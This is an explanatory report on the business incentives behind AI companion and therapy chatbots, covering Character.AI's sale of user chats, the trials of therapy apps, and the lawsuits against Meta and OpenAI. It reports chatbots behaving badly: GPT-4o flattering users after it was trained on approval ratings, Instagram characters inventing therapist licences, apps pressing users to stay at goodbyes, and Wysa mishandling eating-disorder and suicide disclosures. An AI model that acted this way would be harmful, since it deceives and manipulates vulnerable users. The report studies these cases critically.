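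But the need for continuity also makes the chats valuable to a business, because a shared history makes a character hard to replace. The new owner could also train models on the chats or use them to choose advertisements. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports a warning from the Consumer Federation of America that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit the chats.

Nobody has published a separate price for the chats. Even if they accounted for the whole bid, and the brand, the app and the models were worth nothing, the buyer would be paying less than $2 for each adult US account. That is tiny compared with the harm that exposure could do to someone who had described an affair or a suicide attempt. The price cannot reflect that harm because the buyer does not bear it.

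### Consent and the privacy ombudsman

The US Trustee and the states wanted a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on whether and how a company may sell personal data. At the end of October, the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that she must identify privacy problems and propose protections before the company transfers any assets, though the decision remains the judge's.

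*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November depends on a court order that lets the chats move without further consent from users. The contract's promises about users' privacy end when the sale closes. The states argued that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. The company said in its December announcement that the buyer is committed to high standards of safety and privacy. Users could rely on that commitment far more if the judge wrote it into the sale order.

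In an important concession, the company says the final terms exclude all accounts of users under 18, and any data associated with them, from the sale to Smirks and Pangs. November's headlines about the sale of 2.1 million minors' chats are therefore out of date, if the court approves those terms and the company carries them out.

The exclusion may still miss some chats written by minors. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult would appear as an adult in the company's records unless its age checks had caught her. The states also want to protect chats that people wrote as minors, and a 19-year-old user may have years of them in what is now an adult account.

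The models are a harder problem. They also go to the buyer, and because the company trained them on users' conversations, deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model learned from them. Jones wants the judge to pause the sale of the models until someone has established what data went into them. He points to a 2022 case in which the Federal Trade Commission required the owners of Kurbo, a weight-loss program for children, to destroy models built with data from children under 13. A similar order here could leave Smirks and Pangs with a much less valuable platform and leave attached users with characters that no longer seemed the same.

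Saubestre proposes that users should at least have to opt in before their data goes to a new owner. This would resolve most of the conflict between privacy and continuity, because people who want to keep a character could agree to the transfer, while the chats of anyone who did not reply would be left out of the sale. The buyer would also get fewer chats. The app has 12 million monthly users worldwide but about 19 million adult accounts in the United States alone, so at least 7 million of those accounts belong to people who no longer use it regularly, and continuity is little reason to transfer their chats.

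These former users are also the least likely to know about the sale. In a court filing, the company counted about 163 million current and past users and argued that they are not creditors entitled to formal notice. It also said that contacting them all, even by email, would cost too much, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*. It planned to tell them through its blog and app instead. Users can still delete their accounts, but someone who confided in a character three years ago and then left has little reason to check the blog or app.

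## Therapy apps: a remedy that is meant to end

A companion app sells a relationship with no planned end, so one that keeps the same users for years is arguably working as promised. Treatment for depression has a goal, and clinicians measure progress towards it with short questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which scores symptoms from 0 to 27. Once the score is low and stays low, most patients can stop. A therapy app that keeps the same users for years has therefore probably failed many of them. This makes therapy the hardest case for critics who say that a paid remedy must prolong the need it serves, because they would be wrong if a company could sell a chatbot that helps people get better and then stop using it.

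### Therapists also earn from return visits

Human therapists who charge by the session have a similar conflict of interest, because patients who recover stop paying. But professional duty restrains them. Novakovic (2025) explains in *Does your therapy bot really care about you?* that psychologists owe their patients a fiduciary duty, a legal and ethical obligation to act in the patient's best interests. A regulator such as the Psychology Board of Australia can discipline psychologists who breach it. Therapy aims to help patients handle their problems without the psychologist.

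Limited time also discourages therapists from keeping patients too long, perhaps more reliably than ethics does. A therapist with 25 appointments a week and a waiting list loses no income when a patient recovers, because the next person takes the slot. A subscription app can sign up new customers whether or not old ones leave, so every recovery costs it a subscription. It therefore has a stronger financial reason to keep people than a busy therapist does, and its maker owes them no comparable duty.

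Therapy also makes it harder to object to attachment itself. Therapists try to build a "working alliance", in which the patient trusts the therapist and they agree on what the treatment is for. Patients with a stronger alliance tend to improve more. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, found the same pattern among users of a therapy app called Ash. But a survey of chatbot users, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, found that people with a stronger alliance also used their chatbot more often. A bond may help someone recover, keep her coming back, or both, and we can't tell which from a high alliance score.

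### Woebot and the price of promising a cure

Woebot was a friendly chatbot that used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and test unhelpful thoughts. It launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017 and followed scripts rather than generating replies as a language model does. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) compared it with written information in a two-week trial. The students who used Woebot became less depressed, but the researchers did not find the additional benefit for anxiety that they had predicted. Most of the students used it nearly every day.

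Alison Darcy, one of the researchers, founded the company that sold Woebot. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gave a Woebot product for postnatal depression a "breakthrough" designation. This speeds up review but is not approval, which the company never obtained. It closed the app on 30 June 2025, after giving users about two months' notice and letting them download their conversations, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Darcy told Aguilar (2025), a reporter for the health news site STAT, that the product ended because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

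Those requirements depend on what a company claims. According to slides on the FDA's website, a company must demonstrate that its chatbot is safe and effective if it claims the chatbot can diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder, but not if it offers help with stress or "emotional wellbeing". The presenter knew of no AI chatbot that the FDA had cleared.

A company can therefore avoid the expense by not promising a cure. But that promise separates treatment from companionship, and a regulator or a disappointed customer could hold the company to it. Woebot's closure suggests that it is much harder for a company to sell a remedy that is meant to end than to sell open-ended support.

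### Therabot: relief in about six hours

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a chatbot that, unlike Woebot, uses generative AI to compose its replies. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes it as the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial. The trial had 210 participants, according to *The Digital Mirror*, a review of the field. They had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and the researchers randomly assigned them to use Therabot or to wait for it.

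Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that, among Therabot users, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, symptoms of anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%. Jacobson, the senior researcher, considers the results comparable to those of the best outpatient therapy. However, he was comparing his trial with other studies, since none of its participants saw a therapist as part of the experiment. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) rates the evidence as excellent, but the control group was on a waiting list, which is easy to outperform because people on it know they are getting no treatment and some may put off seeking other help.

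A tougher comparison would give the control group something to do. *AI Mental Health Apps*, an assessment by the American children's media charity Common Sense Media, describes a trial that did this. People who talked to ELIZA, a decades-old program with no modern AI, improved more than those who used a purpose-built AI chatbot. Some of the benefit of therapy chatbots may come from regularly sitting down to put a problem into words.

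Participants used Therabot for about six hours in total, the equivalent of about eight therapy sessions, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). The average Character.AI user spends that long on the app in three days. Participants still formed a bond with Therabot, rating their working alliance with it at about 3.6 out of 5. Dartmouth describes this score as in line with those for human therapists, while *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review, calls it moderate. Jacobson told Digital Health Insights that he had not expected people to treat the software almost like a friend.

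So people can become attached to a chatbot without spending much time on it, and a few hours of use may be enough to relieve symptoms. That is encouraging, but no company's revenue depended on how long these participants kept using Therabot. If a company spent two years testing ways to increase renewals, the treatment might take longer than six hours.

### Ash: a therapy app with investors

Slingshot AI launched Ash as a free app in July 2025, calling it "the first AI designed for therapy". The company had by then raised $93 million from Andreessen Horowitz and other venture capital firms, according to its press release *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025). Co-founder Neil Parikh told Tech Brew that the company grew out of a wish to ease the shortage of therapists (*This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist*, 2025). Hull and colleagues report that Slingshot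 trained its model on more than 900,000 hours of anonymised transcripts related to mental health.

The study followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety, recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. After ten weeks, depression scores had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety scores by 0.79. Both improvements lasted a year. Participants also became less lonely and more socially active, the opposite of what we would expect if the app were displacing social contact.

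The study had no comparison group, though, so many of them might have felt better ten weeks later anyway. The researchers also sorted participants by how their symptoms and social lives changed, and classed 57.2% as non-responders. Slingshot helped fund the study. Three of the study's five authors are current or former Slingshot employees, and the other two hold shares in the company or have received a research grant from it.

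A second company study is larger but has the same weakness. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,284 new users at the start and after four weeks. Their sleep, life satisfaction and relationships improved a little, and they left home on 5.1 days a week, up from 4.8. The researchers rightly describe this as inconsistent with the idea that Ash replaces other people, but not as direct evidence against it.

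These users spent a median of 2,341 minutes, or 39 hours, on Ash in 28 days, more than six times what Therabot's participants averaged over their whole trial. Some of that was probably idle time with the app left open, since the median user sent only 510 messages. The sample also left out anyone who had stopped answering surveys by the fourth week, and the researchers confirm that its members used Ash more than a random sample did. But these people spent about two hours per active day on Ash, as much as the average user spends on Character.AI.

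Van Swearingen and colleagues found that people who used Ash on more days improved slightly more, and they suggest encouraging users to return regularly. This advice, which also suits the company, rests on a correlation that accounts for about 1% of the differences between users, and people who are feeling better may find it easier to keep up a habit. A therapist might also recommend weekly sessions, but would usually plan for the treatment to end.

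### Who leaves, and why

A company that wanted to show that users stop needing its remedy would report how many left because they were better. Neither study of Ash reports this, although the first comes close. Nearly all its participants used the app in the first two weeks, 54% were still using it in weeks 7 to 10, and 35% used it at all in the second half of the year. By then the median participant sent no messages, but average depression was still well below its starting level.

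This could mean that the remedy worked and people no longer needed it, or that they gave up on the app and either recovered on their own or did not recover. In the published figures, 193 of the 299 participants did not use Ash in the second half of the year, and 128 of the 299 had been classed as improving by week ten. The share of leavers who had been classed as improving is therefore between 11% (22 of 193), if every non-responder left, and 66% (128 of 193), if every improver left. Slingshot has the records to calculate the exact share.

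Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge the same gap, noting that people may drop out because they feel particularly bad or because they feel well. Asking departing users one question, and sending them a PHQ-9 a month later, would close much of it.

Slingshot's advertising makes the problem worse. In its App Store listing, the company claims that 91% of users met their goals or made progress, and that users gain about one more meaningful real-world relationship on average. Both figures cover only people who talk to Ash at least a few times a week. They leave out everyone who quit because it did not help, as well as those who got better and stopped, who ought to be a therapy app's best advertisement.

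### A chatbot built to say goodbye

In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested a very short remedy with 254 adults in the United States and Britain who had been through a breakup. They randomly assigned 121 participants to one conversation of about 20 minutes with a chatbot called *overit*, while the other 133 only answered questionnaires.

The conversation has four stages. First, the chatbot asks what happened. It then looks for a belief that is keeping the person stuck, such as "I'll never find love again", and examines the evidence for it. Next, it asks the person to consider another explanation. Finally, it helps them put into words what has changed and ends the conversation. A second AI process checks whether the conversation has reached each milestone, including a natural ending, and the session stops after 18 turns at most. The designers told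 the chatbot to finish with a "warm, definitive closure message". In a test of companion apps, by contrast, the apps answered more than a third of farewells by trying to keep the user talking.

Participants rated their distress on a 16-item scale, with an average score of about 36 at the start.

| Average fall in distress | Chatbot session | Questionnaires only |
|---|---|---|
| After 7 days | 9.2 points | 3.7 points |
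| After about 36 days | 9.8 points | 7.3 points |

The chatbot seems to have sped up a recovery that was happening anyway. That is still worthwhile, since a month of misery is a long time. But a third of participants had dropped out by the seventh day. The comparison group had no conversation of any kind, so a sympathetic chat without the four stages might have worked as well. The breakups were also 18 months old on average, and nearly a third of participants had a new partner, so most were not freshly heartbroken.

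Such a product is hard to sell at a profit. The company in the earlier invented example spent $50 on advertising to win each customer. If it charged $20 for a single session, it would lose $30 per customer. It would need a much higher price, free publicity or someone other than the user to pay. A brief remedy can plausibly work, but the subscription model gives companies little reason to build one.

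### Treatment that feeds the condition

With some conditions, a chatbot can prolong a need much more directly than by displacing friends. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often seek reassurance, such as that the door is locked or that a frightening thought does not make them dangerous. Reassurance brings relief for a while, so they learn to ask again. The standard treatment withholds it so that patients learn the anxiety passes by itself. A chatbot that is available all night and always reassures them does the opposite, and Common Sense Media warns that the harm may grow with use.

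The same applies to avoidance. A teenager who is afraid of other people may feel better after telling a chatbot about a party she skipped, but be no closer to going to the next one. In such cases, the critics' loop is a clinical pattern that therapists knew about long before companies sold chatbots.

Common Sense Media tested five mental health apps between January and April 2026, and Stanford psychiatrists reviewed the transcripts. The testers posed as children and teenagers, so the results are weaker evidence about adults. The worst-rated app was the consumer version of Wysa, which has more than 6 million users. It celebrated weight loss after a tester described signs of an eating disorder. When a tester disclosed suicidal thoughts, the app let them leave its crisis procedure by choosing "You misunderstood". It also raised no objection when a tester said they had ended a real relationship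 to be with Wysa.

The testers found streaks, coins and badges in some of the apps, and noted that Wysa's replies consistently ended with a question that prolonged the conversation. An App Store reviewer makes the same complaint about Ash. A reward for a 30-day streak has no obvious clinical purpose for someone who felt well on day 12. Ending on a question is weaker evidence of a retention strategy than a badge, because questions are a normal part of therapy.

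Slingshot has published more reassuring evidence about how Ash handles crises. Its software scans messages for signs of suicide risk, and a slower AI model checks the flagged messages (Stamatis and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Simulations*). Hull and colleagues report that an audit of 20,000 real conversations found no suicide-related case in which Ash failed to direct the user to help. But their pilot excluded people with active suicidal thoughts or psychosis, so its good results do not extend to those most at risk.

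The founder Joe Braidwood closed his therapy app, Yara AI, in November 2025 because he decided the risk was too great. He wrote that AI becomes dangerous "the moment someone truly vulnerable reaches out", according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). Two of the apps that Common Sense Media was testing, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores in April 2026. They had reported more than 3 million users between them, who got no notice and no referral to other care, whereas a therapist who abandoned her patients like that could lose her licence.

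### Who pays, and for what

These products differ as much in who pays for them as in how they work.

| Product | Who pays | What the payer has reason to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Woebot | Investors, research grants, partner organisations | Growth, and evidence of benefit |
| Therabot and *overit*, in their trials | Research teams | A measurable fall in symptoms |
| Ash, at launch | Venture capital firms | More users and more use |
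| Tee | Users | Renewal |
| Alongside | School districts | Whatever persuades a district to renew |

Tee is a chatbot from Talkspace, a company known for online sessions with human therapists. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, it launched in June 2026 and costs $19.99 a month after a free week. Replika charged the same monthly price in 2024. Talkspace does not call Tee therapy. Its revenue from Tee depends on renewals, just as the critics describe, although the company could also gain if Tee led users to its therapists.

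Schools pay for the app Alongside and provide it to their pupils. It disables the chat after 60 messages in three hours. A company that sold messages to teenagers would have little reason to impose such a limit, but a school does not benefit when a pupil spends the night chatting. The app also alerts school staff when a pupil seems to be at risk. When testers simulated a crisis, a real person telephoned the pupil's guardian within 15 minutes.

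But a better incentive doesn't guarantee a better result. In the largest study of Alongside, pupils' distress had fallen after one month, but the improvement across all pupils had disappeared by the third month, though pupils who started out more distressed did better. The study found largely no effect on depression, anxiety or loneliness. School districts may also have a bad reason to renew if a chatbot lets them avoid hiring a counsellor.

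Employers and insurers are the other obvious payers, and Talkspace hopes that employers will buy Tee. An employer gains when its staff recover, but it cannot read their conversations, so it may judge the product by how much they use it. An insurer could pay by outcome, but it would want proof that the product treats something, and the company would again face the FDA's requirements and their cost. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* says an AI tool is "just a prototype, not a business" if it has no plan for reimbursement.

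A public health service may have the best incentive of all. Because it has a fixed budget and a waiting list, it benefits when a patient finishes treatment, as the busy therapist does. Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, studied a chatbot made by the British company Limbic, which supported people attending group therapy in England's National Health Service. The chatbot supplements a course of treatment that human therapists run and bring to an end.

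### Invented licences

Companion characters can claim a therapist's authority without taking on any of a therapist's duties. For 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, a reporter told a character on Instagram that she was severely depressed and asked about its qualifications. It falsely claimed to be a licensed psychologist with a doctorate and ten years' experience, and gave a made-up licence number. Users had created most of these characters with a tool from Meta, Instagram's owner, and a language model playing a therapist will naturally make up credentials.

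A therapy character that falsely claims a licence can displace treatment, because it gives a depressed person the impression that she has already found professional help and need not look further. Some characters also discourage her from looking. Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026) describes a test of five therapist characters on Character.AI, in which several encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals.

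### The Illinois law and the people without a therapist

In August 2025, Illinois reserved therapy for licensed professionals and barred AI from conducting it, though therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. Slingshot blocked Ash in the state in response. Anyone there who downloads the app sees a message asking them to email their legislators about "misguided legislation" (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026, the company also withdrew Ash from the United Kingdom, citing concerns that it might break regulations (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*). Ash was still available in the American App Store in October. Its listing now offers "mental health and emotional support" and states that Ash cannot give medical advice, but still promises each user the right "therapeutic style".

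Slingshot mainly complains that the law removes apps built for mental health but not general-purpose chatbots. The complaint has some merit, since a person in Chicago who cannot open Ash can still tell ChatGPT about her panic attacks. Hull and colleagues report harmful responses from Ash in 6.2% of tests, against 18% to 52% for leading general-purpose models. The company had an interest in that result, and newer models may do better. Still, a law that moves distressed people from a specialised product to a general-purpose one could easily make them less safe.

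The broader objection is that many people have no affordable human alternative. According to ScienceBlog, nearly 75% of Therabot's participants were receiving no other treatment, so for them the chatbot did not replace other care. Many wrote to it late at night, when no therapist would have been available. A good therapist is the wrong standard for judging an app when the person using it faces a six-month wait or cannot pay.

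The shortage of therapists is a reason to offer people something that works, but it does not show that a given app works. It also makes an app's failures more harmful. A patient whose therapist overlooks an eating disorder may have a doctor who notices it, while someone with only an app has nobody else to notice. A teenager who believes she is already using a clinical tool may also be less likely to ask for other help when the app fails her.

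A narrower law could forbid chatbots from claiming to be licensed and require evidence from any company that advertises an effect on depression, while still letting people talk to chatbots about their troubles. Illinois went further. Researchers could measure the effects by comparing distressed people there with similar people in neighbouring states, to see whether those who lost access to Ash found a therapist, turned to ChatGPT or went without help.

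## Meta and OpenAI: sellers with a part in the harm

Most of the companies covered so far sold relief from troubles they hadn't caused, such as a bereavement or a long wait for a therapist. The recursive version of the critics' argument applies only to a seller whose own product helped cause the need. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are the obvious candidates. Courts ruled on part of the case against Meta in 2026. The case against OpenAI rests mainly on what the company has published about its models and on lawsuits that have barely begun.

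### Friends for people who have too few

In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the average American has fewer than three friends but wants about 15. He expected people to use AI for many social tasks, but thought it would probably not replace in-person friendships. He said any stigma around virtual therapists and girlfriends would fade as society found words for their value. In another interview that May, which Fortune (2025) quotes, he predicted that people would want a system that understands them "in the way that their feed algorithms do".

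Zuckerberg's numbers are poorly supported. Pixel Envy's *Meta's A.I. Television* matches his figure of fewer than three friends to a 2021 survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The survey found that about half of Americans had three or fewer close friends, which does not show that the average is below three. Zuckerberg gave no source for the figure of 15, though many people clearly do want more company than they have.

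Zuckerberg's main defence was that people know what is valuable in their own lives. Patel, who called himself fairly libertarian on the matter, doubted that someone using TikTok would say they were happy with the time spent on it. The same doubt applies to Instagram, so Meta is proposing to relieve loneliness while also running a product that people may use more than they would like.

Meta offers its chatbot for free and earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Since December 2025, it has used people's conversations with its AI, in most countries, to help choose the posts and advertisements they see. It can therefore profit from what lonely users confide in the chatbot.

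### What the courts found about Meta

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley said that her addiction to social media began in childhood and damaged her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

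The New Mexico case was broader. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law, and PPC Land reports that it set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then ruled in August that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community that a court can order those responsible to fix. Tech Policy Press quotes his finding that New Mexico has a teenage mental health crisis and that Meta's platforms are "a significant contributing cause".

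| Case | Outcome | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaley, Los Angeles | Jury found negligence by Meta and YouTube | $6 million | Meta has appealed |
| New Mexico, jury | 75,000 consumer law violations | $375 million | Meta has said it will appeal |
| New Mexico, judge | Public nuisance | $567 million | Meta has said it will appeal |
| Nearly all other states | Settlement | Up to $18 billion | Needed court approval when announced |

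*YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026) reports that YouTube is also challenging the Los Angeles verdict. Meta maintains that teenage mental health is complex and that nobody can link it to a single app. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports a partial answer from Biedscheid, who held that the other causes of the crisis do not relieve Meta of the duty to deal with its own share.

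The settlement with the states is the largest sum but the weakest evidence, because it ended a trial in Oakland, California, in its second week, before the jury reached a verdict. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) notes that Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms were too soft. Meta has also settled with individual teenagers, though thousands of cases remain. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that in late October Meta settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant.

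None of these courts found that Meta had made people lonely. The claims concerned depression, anxiety, disordered eating and sexual exploitation, all involving young people, whereas Zuckerberg was talking about the average American. The critics' argument depends on these harms leading to loneliness, which the rulings don't establish, though a depressed 15-year-old may well stop seeing her friends.

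Meta can now offer the remedy to some of the people who were harmed as children. 404 Media reported in 2025 that minors could no longer use AI Studio, Meta's tool for making characters. But Kaley and many others who joined Instagram at nine or ten are old enough to talk to any AI friend that Meta offers to adults.

### Whether harm from a feed is AI harm

A recommendation algorithm is AI in the ordinary technical sense, a model trained on past behaviour to predict what a person will watch, tap or share. The feed shows her the posts the model ranks highest. Zuckerberg used the feed as his example of how well an AI friend might know someone.

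The trials did not isolate that algorithm's role. A US legal provision called Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so Kaley's lawyers attacked the design instead, especially infinite scroll and autoplay. Neither feature needs AI, and even a feed in date order can scroll forever. The states' 2023 complaint did name recommendation algorithms, along with infinite scroll and push notifications, according to TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial* (2026), but the settlement did not establish how much each contributed to the harm.

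The New Mexico case comes closest to a ruling on the algorithms. News From The States reports that the judge counted "addictive algorithms" as part of the nuisance. Yet he left them in place, along with autoplay and infinite scroll, because Meta's competitors use the same features and restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) quotes psychologist Sophia Choukas-Bradley, who was disappointed because she thinks those features play a very important role in problematic use.

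AI probably contributed to the harm, but nobody has measured how much. That gap matters little to the moral charge against Meta, because a company owes the same to a person it hurt whether it used a neural network or a badly designed scroll bar. AI's role matters only for the wider claim that the AI industry as a whole creates its own customers, and the rulings are poor evidence for that.

### GPT-4o: from flattery to withdrawal

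OpenAI's link to the harm is much more direct than Meta's, because the product that created the attachment was a chatbot. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT from May 2024. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that led the model to flatter people and agree with them, even when they described bad plans or strange beliefs. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the mistake in two posts. In training, a model gets scores for its replies and shifts towards replies that score well. The company had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened the other scores that kept flattery in check. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

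Here the design drifted towards what pleases people, without anyone wishing them ill. This supports the critics' account of how the drift happens but not of the motive, because the scores measured approval rather than revenue. Users' complaints were among the reasons OpenAI reversed the change.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users reacted much as Replika's had in 2023, saying that they had lost a friend or that the new model was cold. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, who paid $20 a month or more. He later called the sudden removal a mistake and said that people seemed more attached to particular models than they had been to earlier technology.

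People on the free plan had also been able to use GPT-4o. Those who had grown fond of it now had to pay to get it back, so for a few months OpenAI was selling relief from a loss it had caused. It is hard to call this a scheme, because the company had tried to take the model away from everyone and gave in to protest, and running an old model alongside a new one costs money.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing that it would. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

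By a rough calculation, OpenAI had little money at stake. If the 0.1% refers to the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, about 800,000 were still choosing GPT-4o. Even if all of them paid $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would lose $192 million a year, or about 1% of its annualized revenue of $20 billion. A company like Luka, whose business is attachment, could not give up its most attached customers so easily. OpenAI also had a reason to drop the model, because several families were suing it over suicides they blamed on conversations with GPT-4o.

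### OpenAI's count of emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate of how many people rely on ChatGPT emotionally. It counted conversations with signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This definition is closer to dependence than to attachment. In a given week, about 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of this pattern.

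Even 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people, and the count probably misses some. A man who has stopped seeing his brother because he talks to ChatGPT every night will be counted only if he writes something that reveals it. OpenAI acknowledged that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimates could change as its methods improved. Outsiders cannot check the figure without access to the chats.

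The same announcement described a newly trained version of GPT-5 that was meant to encourage users' ties with other people. In OpenAI's automated tests on difficult conversations about emotional reliance, 97% of the new version's replies met the company's standard, up from 50% for the previous GPT-5. Users had complained that the previous version was cold after it replaced GPT-4o in August, so a model can evidently seem cold and still handle emotional dependence badly.

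OpenAI wrote both the standard and the tests. The tests score single replies, so they cannot show whether anyone became less dependent. The company has the records to check whether people who showed signs of reliance in one month still showed them six months later, and whether they were using ChatGPT more or less.

Its other safeguards include parental controls and reminders to take a break during long sessions. In August 2026, it added ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter limits.

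### The states' lawsuits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the chatbot of "pretending to be their fake friend".

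The states are suing OpenAI under consumer protection law and accuse it of recklessly pursuing profit, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). New Mexico's jury applied the same kind of law to Meta. The states also allege that ChatGPT fosters dangerous emotional dependencies and that OpenAI misled parents, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026). Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, presents the suits as extending the states' scrutiny from social media to AI.

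OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and that it wants rules for the whole industry rather than one company. Florida had already sued in June, and private plaintiffs have filed dozens of suits.

These are still allegations, and the most serious ones, about suicide and violence, don't depend on the critics' argument about loneliness. A chatbot that coached a teenager to hurt himself would be dangerous even if he had used it once and felt nothing for it. The claim about agreeableness is more relevant, and OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update will presumably help the states. But that update lasted only a few days, so the states would have to show that the flattery was there before and after it.

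### Product, repair or duty

When the firm that caused a harm offers protection against it, the protection can be a product, a safety feature, a way to attract customers, or more than one of these. GPT-4o's return was a product, since people had to subscribe to get it. A break reminder is free and comes with ChatGPT whether or not the user wants it, so it is more like a safety feature, such as the guard on a power saw. It may still help sell ChatGPT. Parents who feel reassured by ChatGPT for Teens are more likely to let their children use it, and OpenAI will keep some of those children as adult customers.

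Neither is strictly a repair. A safeguard protects future users but doesn't help people who have already been harmed. To repair the harm of dependence, a company would have to help those who are already dependent, for instance by paying for a counsellor of their choice. OpenAI comes closest by training its model to steer people towards friends and family, because this can reach someone who is already dependent.

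A safeguard is a legal duty if the company may not remove it. OpenAI chose most of its safeguards and could later weaken them. *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (Katz, 2026) reports that the eight states want tougher ones. A court order or settlement would make those binding. The legal process is further along for Meta. In New Mexico, if the ruling survives appeal, Meta must limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, put warnings on its platforms and restrict its AI chatbots. *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (ABC7 New York, 2026) reports that the states' settlement sets a default limit of two hours a day for minors, which comes to about 60 hours a month.

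New Mexico's order also requires Meta to pay to repair the harm, through treatment that Meta does not sell. Judge Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, of which $420 million will go to treatment for young people and the rest to prevention, screening and other costs over five years, according to NPR's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*.

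### Three kinds of chatbot addiction

Some people want to stop using a chatbot and cannot. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how such people describe their problem. They searched Reddit for posts about chatbot addiction written between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and April 2025, and kept 334 posts and comments in which people described their own experience. Three researchers sorted these by what had drawn the person in, what symptoms they reported and what they had tried to do about it.

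| Type | Entries | What holds the person |
|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Endless stories with invented or borrowed characters |
| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | A bond with a character as friend, partner or therapist |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | One question after another |

The remaining 110 entries gave too little detail to classify. Shen and colleagues think all three types depend on what they call the "AI genie", meaning that a user can get exactly what she wants, in unlimited amounts, just by typing a sentence.

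People in the largest group wanted to live in a story more than they wanted company. Maladaptive daydreaming, a habit of fantasising so much that it interferes with life, came up in 22 of the entries and had often begun before the chatbot. The critics' picture of a lonely person with a substitute friend is at best half right for this group and fits the companion group better. One member of the companion group described crying over the time spent on something imaginary, carrying on because it felt good, and ending up lonely again. Others liked having someone they could not hurt.

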